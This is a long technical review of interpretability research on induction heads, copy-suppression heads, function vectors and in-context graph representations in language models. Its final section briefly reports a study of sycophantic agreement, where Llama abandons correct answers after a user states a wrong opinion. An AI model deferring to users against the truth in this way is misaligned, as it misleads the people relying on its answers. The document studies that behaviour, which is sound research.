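### Training a model with less reason to copy

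Ablation shows what a finished model relies on, but not whether the model had to learn verbatim copying first. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the training. Its method, HAPAX, is named after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

During ordinary training, every token contributes to the loss, the penalty for poor predictions. HAPAX leaves out each token that completes a pair already seen in the same context. The set of omitted positions is

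M = { j : (x_{i−1}, x_i) = (x_{j−1}, x_j) for some earlier i }

and the loss is the average of −log p(x_t | x_{<t}) over the positions outside M. In "the cat purred, and later the cat purred again", the second "cat" and the second "purred" do not count. The second "the" does count, because "later the" is a new pair.

This removes the reward for copying and also penalises it. At every position that counts towards the loss, the correct token has not followed the current token earlier in the context, so an induction head that promotes an earlier continuation is always wrong there.

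Şahin and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters each on 41.7 billion tokens, one in the ordinary way and one with HAPAX, which left out 31.7% of the tokens. They tested copying on repeated sequences of random tokens. At step 5,000, the ordinary model continued 93.7% of them correctly and the HAPAX model 13.3%. A third model, for which they left out the same number of tokens at random, scored 93.5%, so the drop in copying came from which tokens they left out rather than how many. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads had a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with one in the HAPAX model.

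The HAPAX model still copied a little. At the end of training (step 19,900), its copying accuracy was 66% below the ordinary model's, a smaller gap than at step 5,000. The title of an early version of the work, *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025), was therefore too strong.

They then gave both models 34 "abstractive" tasks, in which the prompt gives five worked examples and the model has to produce an answer instead of extracting it from the text. A prompt might pair Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then ask about Egypt. Some tasks have so few possible answers that the right one could appear in the examples by chance, so they ran each task a second time with examples that never had the same answer as the question.

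| Tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX | Ordinary model, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Linguistic (e.g. plurals) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Translation into English | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentence-level (e.g. sentiment) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |

In the standard version, 22 tasks showed a statistically significant difference, and HAPAX did better on 13 of them. With the answer excluded, it did better on 26 of 28.

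The second comparison probably overstates the HAPAX model's ability. When a task has very few possible answers and none of the five examples shows the right one, a model that has learned not to repeat earlier continuations has an advantage even if it doesn't understand the task. On sentiment, the ordinary model scored 2.7% in this setting and the HAPAX model 36.8%. Tasks whose scores hardly change when the right answer is left out of the examples are better evidence. The HAPAX model formed 76.6% of plurals correctly, against 63.9% for the ordinary model, and 78.2% of past tenses, against 55.3%. A model can evidently learn to produce new answers from examples without first becoming good at verbatim copying.

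The evidence on copying by meaning is thinner because neither model could translate well, but Şahin and colleagues found that concept-copying scores had much the same distribution in both. They also trained a stricter version that leaves out a token if its pair merely resembles an earlier pair, with a cosine similarity above 0.3 for each of the two tokens. This removed 52.5% of the tokens and cut random copying by 89%. Average accuracy over the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%, but translation rose to 7.9% and antonyms rose from 0.7% to 7.3%. These gains are small in absolute terms, but if the two tasks depended on the same mechanism as verbatim copying, one would expect their accuracy to fall the most.

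HAPAX therefore supports parallel mechanisms, and adds that one can develop while training holds the other back. The main comparison uses one training run per method. Two more runs with different random seeds showed similar trends, as did a pair of larger models with 2.8 billion parameters each.

One part of the induction circuit, the previous-token head, seems to be shared with other mechanisms, since it also helps assemble the pieces of a split word. Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer with such a head from the partly trained ordinary model and fed it into a model with random weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the later, untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. So a weak tendency to match can appear once information about previous tokens is available, before training has rewarded any copying. This may be why prefix matching never disappeared under HAPAX.

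Earlier attempts to remove the mechanism directly had failed. When Şahin and colleagues penalised the attention pattern of induction heads in the training text, the pattern weakened, but the model could still copy because heads learned to read the same information from a neighbouring position. A network can evidently copy verbatim in more than one way, so a low prefix-matching score doesn't prove that it has lost the ability.

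### Heads that identify the task

A model that completes "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" must also infer that the task is to name capitals. Earlier research traced this to function vectors, which are outputs of certain attention heads that represent the task. Adding a function vector to the model's activations makes the model perform the task even when the prompt has no useful examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

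To score a head, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average over correct prompts for that task and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They scored heads for induction by their attention on repeated random tokens, as in earlier work.

In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common. In the rest, the overlap was 5–15%. But the two properties are not independent. In most models, the top heads on either score ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other.

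This correlation affects how to interpret the ablations. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, accuracy on tasks with ten worked examples fell more than when they removed random heads. They then repeated the ablation but spared any head in the top 2% by function-vector score. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way did about as little damage as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious damage. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

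The results reversed for the gain from the 50th token to the 500th, the measure behind Olsson and colleagues' claim that induction heads drive in-context learning in general. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more for this gain than function-vector heads did. Verbatim copying may explain this. In their work on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues found that even the ordinary model showed no sudden jump in this measure at positions that no earlier pair could predict, which suggests that the well-known jump mostly reflects verbatim copying.

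The history of individual heads is less tidy. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many of the later function-vector heads had first scored highly on induction, and that score fell as the other rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head go the other way. They offer two conjectures:

- Induction is an early, simpler stage that some heads leave behind. This explains the one-way change, but not the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.
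- Function-vector heads combine induction with something else, and are polysemantic. Their induction scores fall because their attention spreads over more uses. On this view, heads without the induction part should matter less, yet removing them did substantial harm.

The ablations that spare overlapping heads can't distinguish between these conjectures. They show that the model can do without heads that only perform induction, but they leave intact the heads that score highly on both measures, where a general mechanism might have absorbed copying. HAPAX bears on the first conjecture. Şahin and colleagues found that function-vector heads still formed, and still mattered for the abstractive tasks, in a model with few strong induction heads, so an induction stage may be common but not necessary.

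Function-vector heads are also a poor candidate for the general mechanism behind copying by meaning, because they do not seem to carry the word. Feucht and colleagues tested this by moving outputs between translation prompts. When they took the outputs of concept heads from a prompt that translated the Spanish for "child" into Italian, and inserted them into a prompt that translated another word from Japanese into Chinese, Llama-2-7B wrote "child" in Chinese. When they moved the outputs of function-vector heads from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one, the word stayed the same but the answer came out in English. (The same swap from the Spanish–Italian prompt did not turn Chinese into Italian, so the effect depends on the languages.)

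Translation needs both pieces of information, and removing either set of heads damages it. Function-vector heads therefore seem to be a component that verbatim copying and copying by meaning share. The two sets of heads also overlap somewhat, since the same head has the highest concept-copying score and the highest function-vector score in each Llama model.

### Evidence that induction heads match by similarity

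*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) gives the strongest ablation evidence on the other side. Crosbie and Shutova ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix matching on repeated random tokens and removed the top 1% or 3%. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

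The tasks used arbitrary labels. In one, the model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they alternated, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they did not. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B got 91.3% right, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the 1% of its heads with the highest induction scores reduced this to 59.7%, while removing random heads reduced it only to 85.9%.

Another task labelled pairs of words by their categories, such as a fruit with an animal or a piece of furniture with a profession. Crosbie and Shutova chose the examples so that "mango monkey" would never appear when the question was "mango shark", so the model could not copy the label from a line with the same first word.

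They also tried a narrower intervention, which left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy with ten examples when they intervened on 3% of its heads.

| Task | Full model | Induction heads removed | Matching attention blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating letters | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
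| Word pairs | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |

Blocking the matching attention did about four fifths as much damage as removing the heads for the alternating letters, but only a little over half as much for the word pairs, so the heads may also contribute something else to the word pairs. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that induction heads use a "fuzzy" form of matching. If so, the usual description of these heads is too narrow, and exact copying is a special case of what they do.

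Prefix matching was the only criterion used to select the heads. Given the correlation that Yin and Steinhardt found, the top 3% may include function-vector heads, which could account for the damage. Nobody can settle this from the published accuracies, because Yin and Steinhardt tested other tasks and neither of these models.

Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. The labels "Foo" and "Bar" always appear in the examples, so a head can give the right answer by finding the most similar line and copying its label. Yin and Steinhardt used questions whose answers were not in the prompt, so such a head had nothing useful to copy. The HAPAX results fit this explanation, because accuracy in the standard version fell most on the sentence-level tasks (from 39.2% to 9.4%), where the examples often contain the right label.

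Induction heads could then choose a line by its general resemblance to the question but copy a token from it literally. Exact matching would then be a case of similarity matching, but verbatim copying would remain separate from translation, for which Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B seem to rely on other heads. Polysemantic heads that match exactly in some contexts and recognise categories in others would produce the same accuracies. Repeating the word-pair experiment while leaving the top function-vector heads intact would at least show whether the heads that only perform induction can match words that have not appeared earlier in the prompt.

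## How did heads that oppose the right answer in one task turn out to suppress copying in general?

Most of the evidence on whether induction heads match by similarity comes from tasks that researchers chose, so we know less about what these heads do elsewhere. Researchers have a fuller account of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small (layer 10, head 7, both counted from 0), which suppresses copying. They first noticed this head because it lowers the logit of the right answer in one task. They later found that it also lowers the logits of copied words in ordinary text, where the copied word is often wrong.

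### The indirect object circuit

The task is indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". The paper measured performance by the logit difference, which for this prompt is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

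They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads, which works in three main steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

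The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed names through each head's output weights and looked at the five tokens with the highest logits. The original name was among them over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to "Mary", but they lower its logit. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the heads' output weights, the heads passed the same copying test 98% of the time. The circuit did the task better with both heads removed, as its average logit difference rose from about 3.1 to 4.07. Wang and colleagues named them negative name mover heads and guessed that they help the model "hedge" to avoid the heavy training penalty for confident mistakes.

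Olsson and colleagues had separately reported "anti-induction" heads. In repeated text, these heads attend to the token that followed the current one the first time and lower its logit. Wang and colleagues found that their negative name movers also lower the logit of the correct next token in repeated sequences of random tokens. Such sequences have no indirect objects, so describing these heads in terms of indirect objects was probably too narrow.

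### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, proposed a single mechanism behind both behaviours. Suppose the model has read "All's fair in love and":

1. **Prior copying.** Earlier components predict "love" as the next word, and "love" is already in the text.
2. **Attention.** Because of this prediction, head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love".
3. **Suppression.** The head lowers the logit of "love", which lets "war" come out on top.

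Without head 10.7, the model continues with "love" again.

In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers have already raised the logit of "Mary", so the head lowers it. In a repeated random sequence, induction heads have raised the logit of the next token, and the head lowers that. On this account, an anti-induction head doesn't need to search for repeated passages, because it responds to predictions that other heads have made. Suppressing the copied token makes the prediction worse in both tasks, where that token is the right answer, but it can help in ordinary text. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", for example, the earlier layers predict another "Adobe", but the next word is "passwords".

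This fits the definition of containment. Let S be the set of indirect object prompts and g the function "lower the logit of the indirect object". The broader function f is "lower the logit of any token that earlier layers predict and that already appears in the text". f and g agree on S because the earlier layers nearly always predict the indirect object on these prompts.

McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families on both tasks. Among heads with positive scores on both, the scores were strongly correlated, and head 10.7 ranked first on each. But a polysemantic head could oppose the right answer in two tasks for unrelated reasons, so the case for a single mechanism depends on the head's weights and its behaviour in ordinary text.

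### What the weights show

A head's output weights determine how it changes the logits when it attends to a given token. McDougall and colleagues calculated these changes for the whole vocabulary at once:

M_out = W_U W_OV E

Here E holds the model's representation of each token after the first MLP block, W_OV is the head's output matrix (the product W_O W_V from earlier), and W_U turns the result into logits. The column for "love" lists how every token's logit changes when the head attends to "love". If the head suppresses copying, the entry for "love" should be among the lowest in that column.

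For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most, out of about 50,000. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". In real text, when the head gave a token more than a tenth of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

A second calculation concerns where the head attends:

M_match = W_U W_QK E

W_QK is the matrix that the head uses to compare positions. Each row now stands for a token that the model is predicting, and each column for a token that might appear earlier in the text. For 95.72% of tokens, the highest score in the row was in the token's own column. So when the model is predicting "love", an earlier "love" gets a higher score than any other token.

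GPT-2 uses the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them, so a head that just looked for copies of the current token might have passed the test too. To check, McDougall and colleagues replaced the vector for the predicted token with the model's representation of the current one, and the match became much weaker. So when the current token is "and" and the model predicts "love", the head looks for an earlier "love" rather than an earlier "and".

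Both calculations are idealised. The second assumes that the vector at "and" contains only a prediction of one token, but real vectors contain much more. When McDougall and colleagues kept only the part of each real query that lay in the direction of the predicted token, the head's attention often fell considerably. Reducing the earlier tokens to their bare representations lowered attention by a median of 0.09, in a sample where it averaged 0.21. The weights show that the head can match predictions to earlier tokens, but they don't fully explain how strongly it attends to those tokens in practice.

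### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues then measured how much of the head's behaviour their description covers, using an ablation that removes everything the head does except copy suppression. For the word after "All's fair in love and", it works like this:

1. Split the head's output at "and" into separate contributions from each token it attends to.
2. Convert the residual stream just before the head directly into logits, which shows what the model is predicting at that point. Keep the contributions from the 5% of tokens in the text that have the highest predicted probability (here, "love") and replace the others with averages.
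3. From the contribution of "love", keep only the part that lowers the logit of "love" itself. If v is the contribution and u is the output direction for "love", scaled to length 1, what remains is min(0, v·u) u.
4. Compare the model's final predictions with its original ones.

Step 3 discards any direct effect on "war", and it also discards any tendency to raise the logit of "love". McDougall and colleagues applied the procedure to OpenWebText, a reconstruction of the web pages used to train GPT-2, and calculated

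share explained = 1 − D_filtered / D_removed

D is the average KL divergence from the original predictions, which measures how far the predicted probabilities have moved. D_filtered is D when the head performs only copy suppression, and D_removed is D when an average replaces the head's direct contribution to the logits. The share explained was 76.9% overall and 88.1% among the 1% of predictions that depended most on the head.

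Step 2 alone preserved 95.2% of the effect and step 3 alone preserved 81.1%, so the description of what the head writes loses more of the effect than the choice of which tokens it attends to. One reason may be that the head also suppresses related words. In 42% of the cases that McDougall and colleagues examined, the attended word was among the ten most suppressed but not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed word was closely related to it, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". The mechanism may therefore suppress mainly exact copies, but also similar words.

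The 76.9% figure also depends on the measure. The filtered head preserved 82% of the original head's average effect on the loss, but only 45% of the size of the change at each token, ignoring direction. The baseline for unrelated heads is also above zero, since the same filters preserved more than half the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, though none scored as high as head 10.7.

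A more serious limitation is that step 2 uses the head's actual attention weights, so it tests whether the head attends to predicted tokens, but not whether the prediction explains how much attention each one gets. McDougall and colleagues tried a stricter version, which recalculated the attention using only the output directions of the tokens in the text. This preserved 25% of the effect, or 61% when they allowed for related words and fitted two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary. In 39 of the 57 worst remaining failures, the head had attended most to a capitalised word. They take this as a sign that their calculation missed some cases of copy suppression, not that the head was doing something else.

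### Is the narrow behaviour absorbed?

Even with these limits, this is better evidence of absorption than more experiments with Mary and John, because f and g make the same predictions for all such sentences. The weight calculations cover every token in the vocabulary, including tokens that appear in no test prompt. The ablation covers ordinary text, where a head that only opposed indirect objects would have little effect.

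McDougall and colleagues also checked whether a separate mechanism produced the narrow behaviour. They replaced the input that the negative heads received from the name movers with the name movers' output on sentences containing three different names. The negative heads had been attending more to "Mary" than to "John", but this difference in attention fell to 0.08 for head 10.7 and to 0.0006 for head 11.10. So the negative heads don't identify the indirect object independently of the name movers.

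However, these heads take more from the name movers than the predicted name. McDougall and colleagues split the name movers' output into the part along the output direction for "Mary" and the rest. The rest contributed slightly more to head 10.7's preference, but they could not say what it represents.

Copy suppression also helps to explain why removing the name movers does so little damage. When Wang and colleagues removed all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%. This is an example of self-repair, in which later components compensate for a missing one. With the name movers gone, "Mary" is a weaker prediction and the negative heads suppress it less. To measure this, McDougall and colleagues recorded each later component's contribution to the logit difference before the removal (x) and after it (y). Component c's share of the self-repair is

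(y_c − x_c) / Σ_i (y_i − x_i)

The two negative heads together accounted for 39%. Other heads, called backup heads, instead compensate by attending more to "Mary" and copying it.

The two negative heads can also compensate for each other, which may be why removing only one of them had little effect in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The logit difference was 3.27 without head 10.7, 3.13 without head 11.10, and 4.07 with both removed.

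Head 10.7 is probably unusual in having one main role. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) examined the ten features most strongly associated with each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles.

### Facts, falsehoods and other models

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) later gave the same two heads another narrow description. It studied how models choose between facts they have learned and contradictory statements in the prompt. For example, a prompt might contain the statement that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, followed by the same sentence with its last word missing. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 favoured "English", and the paper called such heads factual recall heads.

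Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, repeated the experiment. When they multiplied the two heads' attention to the false word by five, the number of true answers rose from 412 to 5,032 out of 10,000. But we can't tell from these prompts whether the heads suppress falsehoods or copying, because the word available to copy is always false.

Campregher and colleagues tested whether the heads suppress only falsehoods or copying in general by putting the true answer in the prompt. If the heads suppress only falsehoods, strengthening them should not make true answers less common. But GPT-2's share of true answers fell below 90% when they multiplied the heads' attention by five, and below 70% when they multiplied it by ten. The share also fell below 70% in Pythia-6.9B, a much larger model, when they strengthened the corresponding heads by ten times. General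 disruption is an unlikely cause, at least in GPT-2, because strengthening random heads by up to ten times had little effect on the results for the original prompts.

They also found that GPT-2's true answers often didn't require it to recall a fact. In 62% of the original prompts, the sentence's subject contained the right answer. With ten times the attention, the model answered 71% of these correctly, but only 23% of the others. The heads seem to suppress the false word, and the model then gives the true one if something else in the prompt supplies it.

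"Suppresses copying in general" may be less accurate for larger models. In Pythia-6.9B, the influence of some heads depended heavily on the subject matter. One head favoured the copied answer when the answer was a place, but the true answer when it was a language. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) reports that heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B, so that model may have no single head like 10.7. The detailed evidence comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters. McDougall and colleagues also repeated their matching test on GPT-2 medium, where the two heads that stood out were among the three that most opposed the right name. They found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models.

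Nobody has established why such heads form. McDougall and colleagues suggest that the heads might reduce overconfidence, which would support the original guess about hedging, or correct crude copying by earlier layers. If the second explanation is right, copying should appear before suppression in training. Dahiya and Blondin (*Copying Before Suppression*, 2026) found this order in three Pythia models learning the indirect object task. Early in training, copying heads promoted the repeated name, "John", and the smallest model chose the right name only 31.7% of the time. At that point, the head that later suppressed "John" gave the name's second mention less than 1% of its attention. A thousand training steps later, it gave that mention 85%.

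Dahiya and Blondin then transplanted this head's final weights into the early model. In the three models, this produced 35% to 68% of the improvement in logit difference that the rest of training would bring. In these models, suppression helps with the same task it hinders in GPT-2 small, because it acts on the wrong name. But Dahiya and Blondin chose each head by its effect on this task and did not test it on ordinary text, so these heads may or may not suppress copying in general.

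## When is a newly reported ability only induction at work?

Researchers studying head 10.7 started with a narrow observation about names and found a broader mechanism. Some disputes start instead with a report of a new ability, and other researchers reply that a familiar general mechanism, usually induction, already produces it. This happened with the report that language models build maps of what they read. Induction seems to explain much of that result, but perhaps not all of it. The same suspicion arose about a study of why models give in to a user's wrong opinion, but there the evidence points away from induction.

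### Random walks on a grid of words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "milk", at random on a 4×4 grid. They took a random walk on the grid, moving at each step to a word directly above, below or beside the current one, and gave Llama-3.1-8B only the resulting list of words. To continue the list, the model has to name a neighbour of the last word. They measured accuracy as the total probability the model gives to valid neighbours.

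Accuracy rose as the list grew, and the model's activations changed too. Park and colleagues averaged the late-layer activations for each word and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most, called the first two principal components. After a long enough walk, the 16 points formed a recognisable grid. To measure the fit, they used the Dirichlet energy

E = Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖²

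where h_i is the average activation for word i and the sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring words. A low energy means that neighbours on the grid have similar activations. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb steeply, and Park and colleagues concluded that the reorganisation is what allows the model to predict well.

They did consider copying. Their baseline model names a valid neighbour as soon as it has seen the current word once before. If the words came at random from a set of n, the probability of this after l words would be

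1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

With 16 words in the graph, a baseline that only needs the current word to have appeared once before would already be 96% accurate after 50 words of context, whereas Llama needs about a thousand to reach 90%. Park and colleagues compared the curves for larger graphs and found that neither this baseline nor one requiring two earlier appearances matched the model.

But both baselines assume perfect recall after one or two occurrences. Real induction heads may recall unreliably at first and improve with repetition, for instance because several matches together can outweigh an attention sink when a single match cannot. The comparison therefore rules out only induction that copies perfectly.

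### What happens without the induction heads

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, proposes that the model can continue the walk without using the grid. Every step of the walk joins two neighbours, so if "bird" once followed "apple", it is a valid continuation the next time "apple" appears. A model that repeats a word that followed the current one earlier will therefore always output a neighbour. Transformers can learn to do this. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traced an induction circuit that predicts the next state from how often each state has followed the current one.

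Recalling a successor and using a map of the grid give the same answers once the walk has covered every step. The grid has 24 pairs of neighbours, so there are 48 possible steps, counting both directions. A walk of 1,400 words takes each step about 29 times on average, so accuracy at the end of such a walk can't distinguish the two accounts. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses the same task to compare models and indicates when copying an observed successor first becomes possible.

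Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B by their induction scores on repeated random tokens, and separately by how much they attend to the previous token. Setting the outputs of the top heads to zero gave these approximate accuracies:

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
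| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

The induction heads clearly matter, but even if induction would suffice for this task, the model may also use other mechanisms. Without the top 32 induction heads, accuracy was still about twice what guessing among the 16 words would give, and it continued to rise as the walk grew longer, so the remaining model was still learning from the walk.

The remaining accuracy could come from more induction or from a different mechanism. Accuracy kept falling as Arditi went from ablating 4 induction heads to ablating 32, and there is no reason to think that the useful heads end there. To show that induction suffices in this model, Arditi would have to do the reverse, keeping the induction circuit and ablating the rest. The random heads are also a looser control than Crosbie and Shutova's, because Arditi did not draw them from the same layers as the induction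 heads.

Removing the previous-token heads had a different effect, making accuracy level off as context grew. The induction account predicts this, since an induction head needs previous-token heads to find the right position. But removing them also disrupted the grid in the activations, so Park and colleagues' account predicts a loss of accuracy too.

Removing the induction heads is more informative, because accuracy fell to 0.40 while the grid stayed visible. The geometry is therefore not enough for good predictions without those heads, though the heads could still use it as input.

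### How a grid can form without a map

Arditi also explains where the grid might come from. Previous-token heads mix the preceding word into each position, and in a random walk that word is always a neighbour. When researchers average the activations for "apple" over many occurrences, they therefore get "apple" plus a mixture of its neighbours. Arditi models this by giving each word i a random vector e_i and applying a single step:

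ẽ_i = e_i + (1/|N(i)|) Σ_{j∈N(i)} e_j

N(i) is the set of neighbours of word i. The principal components of the 16 vectors show no structure before this step and a clear grid after it.

Random vectors with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, so two mixed vectors are similar only to the extent that they contain the same words. Each of the four inner words of the grid has four neighbours. Adjacent inner words have a cosine similarity of about 0.4, because each now contains a quarter of the other. Diagonal inner words share two neighbours, which gives about 0.1. Opposite corners of the grid share nothing and stay near 0. Similarity therefore falls with distance on the grid, which is why a plot of the principal components shows a grid.

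Individual activations fit this explanation. When "math" follows "plane", for example, its activation tends to lie between the averages for the two words. Another experiment by Park and colleagues also fits. They arranged the days of the week on a ring in shuffled order, and the usual weekly circle stayed in the first two components while the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Mixing adds the neighbours' vectors to a word's existing vector without erasing it, so the old circle could well survive.

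Arditi acknowledges that the toy model leaves some things out. A real head passes the previous word through a matrix that discards much of its content, and the network has many heads and layers. Previous-token heads are also active from the start of the text, while the grid becomes clear only after many words. Part of the delay may arise because a word's average can't include a neighbour that has not yet preceded it, but the toy model doesn't explain how the real activations change over time.

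### Whether the model uses the geometry

A by-product could still be useful. In a preliminary test, Park and colleagues changed the first two principal components of the last word's activation to match those of another word on the grid. The model then gave 55% of its probability to the other word's neighbours, compared with 16% without the change.

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the geometry instead. Ransome found three directions that captured most of it over ten walks on the same grid, and deleted them from the activations. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting three random directions left it at 89.7%. Removing Arditi's top two previous-token heads as well lowered it further. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads help the model, and not a mere side effect. (Ransome's post describes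 Arditi as finding that the loss of induction heads destroys the geometry, but it was the loss of previous-token heads that did so.)

Both interventions are evidence that these directions affect the model's behaviour, but neither shows that the model uses them as a map. On the neighbour-mixing account, the directions contain information about which word is current and which came before it, which is what an induction circuit needs. If the induction heads identify the current word partly by these directions, altering the directions would make the heads look up the wrong word's successors, and deleting the directions would make the lookup less reliable.

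Geometric and induction explanations can therefore both be true. *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (2026) gives an example from image classification, where a model labels a new image by comparing it with labelled ones. Removing a low-dimensional geometry reduced the share of induction heads with an accuracy above 80% from 23.3% to 1.4%. The paper defines induction heads as those that attend most to the example labels, which is looser than Arditi's definition, but the result shows how heads that retrieve an answer can depend on a geometry to find it.

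### Questions that recall can't answer

The two accounts do differ on questions whose answers never followed the current word. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) reproduced the geometry in four models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families and then asked such questions. After the walk, they gave the model pairs of words that illustrated a rule, such as "two steps down", and asked it to apply the rule to a new word.

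The models did poorly. Their best results, around 40%, came on the 4×4 grid. For the two-step rule, even this may overstate how much they used a map. No word can occur in more than one pair, so the prompt's six worked pairs and the question used 13 of the 16 words. A model that guessed among the other three would be right a third of the time. When Lepori and colleagues listed each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle.

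They also found that a small delay could disrupt ordinary next-word prediction. Models did well when the walk was part of their own reply and the next word followed directly, but struggled when the walk was in the user's message, although the geometry was about equally clear. Reliance on induction would explain the difference. When the walk is in the user's message, formatting tokens separate it from the answer, so the current token is no longer the last word of the walk and an induction head would look up the wrong token.

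Lepori and colleagues call the representations largely "inert", which now seems too strong as a general claim. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed complete demonstrations before the question, each with its own walk and arrangement of words, plus worked examples of the two-step rule. Accuracy improved in nine models from seven families. The graph was no easier to decode from the activations, but it was encoded in different directions. Erasing those directions did more damage, relative to erasing random ones, than it did without demonstrations.

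Words two steps apart never follow each other in the walk, so recalling a single successor can't explain this. The model appears to encode the grid in either case, but to use it for such questions mainly when demonstrations show how. The control leaves some doubt because random directions are unlikely to contain anything relevant to the task.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that induction and a representation of the whole graph work side by side even in ordinary graph tracing. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a mixture of walks on a grid and on a ring made of the same words. Both shapes appeared in its activations, in directions at right angles to each other. They say that induction would have produced a single blend, and that it predicts no coherent graph structure. But Arditi's account predicts such structure through neighbour mixing, so the relevant comparison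 is with what neighbour mixing would produce on the same mixed walks.

Their main causal test used two walks that ended with the same word, one on each graph, and copied the activation at that word from the first walk into the second. In a late layer, this transferred almost all of the preference for the first graph's neighbours. It also raised the logits of neighbours that had never been next to that word in the second walk, which they take as evidence against simple replay. However, those neighbours had probably appeared next to the word many times in the first walk, so the copied activation could just have carried the successors that induction had already recalled there.

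Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, withheld some transitions between words from the model. Each position on their hidden 4×4 grid had four words, and each visit showed one at random. Some pairs of words never appeared together in the text, although their positions were neighbours. On these transitions, Gemma-2-27B still gave higher logits to valid neighbours than to other words, though less clearly than on transitions that had appeared.

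Exact recall can't do this, but similarity matching might. Hosseini and colleagues chose four words with similar meanings for each position, such as four animals or four foods. If "cat" and "kitten" share a position, and the text contains "cat bread" but never "kitten bread", the invented head from earlier would match "kitten" with "cat" and promote "bread" without representing a grid. Even a head that matches exactly could succeed if it also promotes words similar to the one it copies. If the text contains "kitten rice", it would promote "rice" and, to some extent, "bread". Repeating the experiment with four unrelated words at each position would remove both shortcuts.

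### A case where induction was not the answer

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied models that abandon a correct answer when the user states a wrong one. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice science questions that it could answer, and added an opinion such as "I believe the answer is (B)". To find the heads responsible, they replaced each head's output at the end of the prompt with its output from a run without the opinion. A few heads in the first 17 of the model's 32 layers had a large effect. On questions where the opinion had always changed the answer, replacing the outputs of four of these heads reduced the rate of agreement to 13.5%. Chen and colleagues call these opinion heads.

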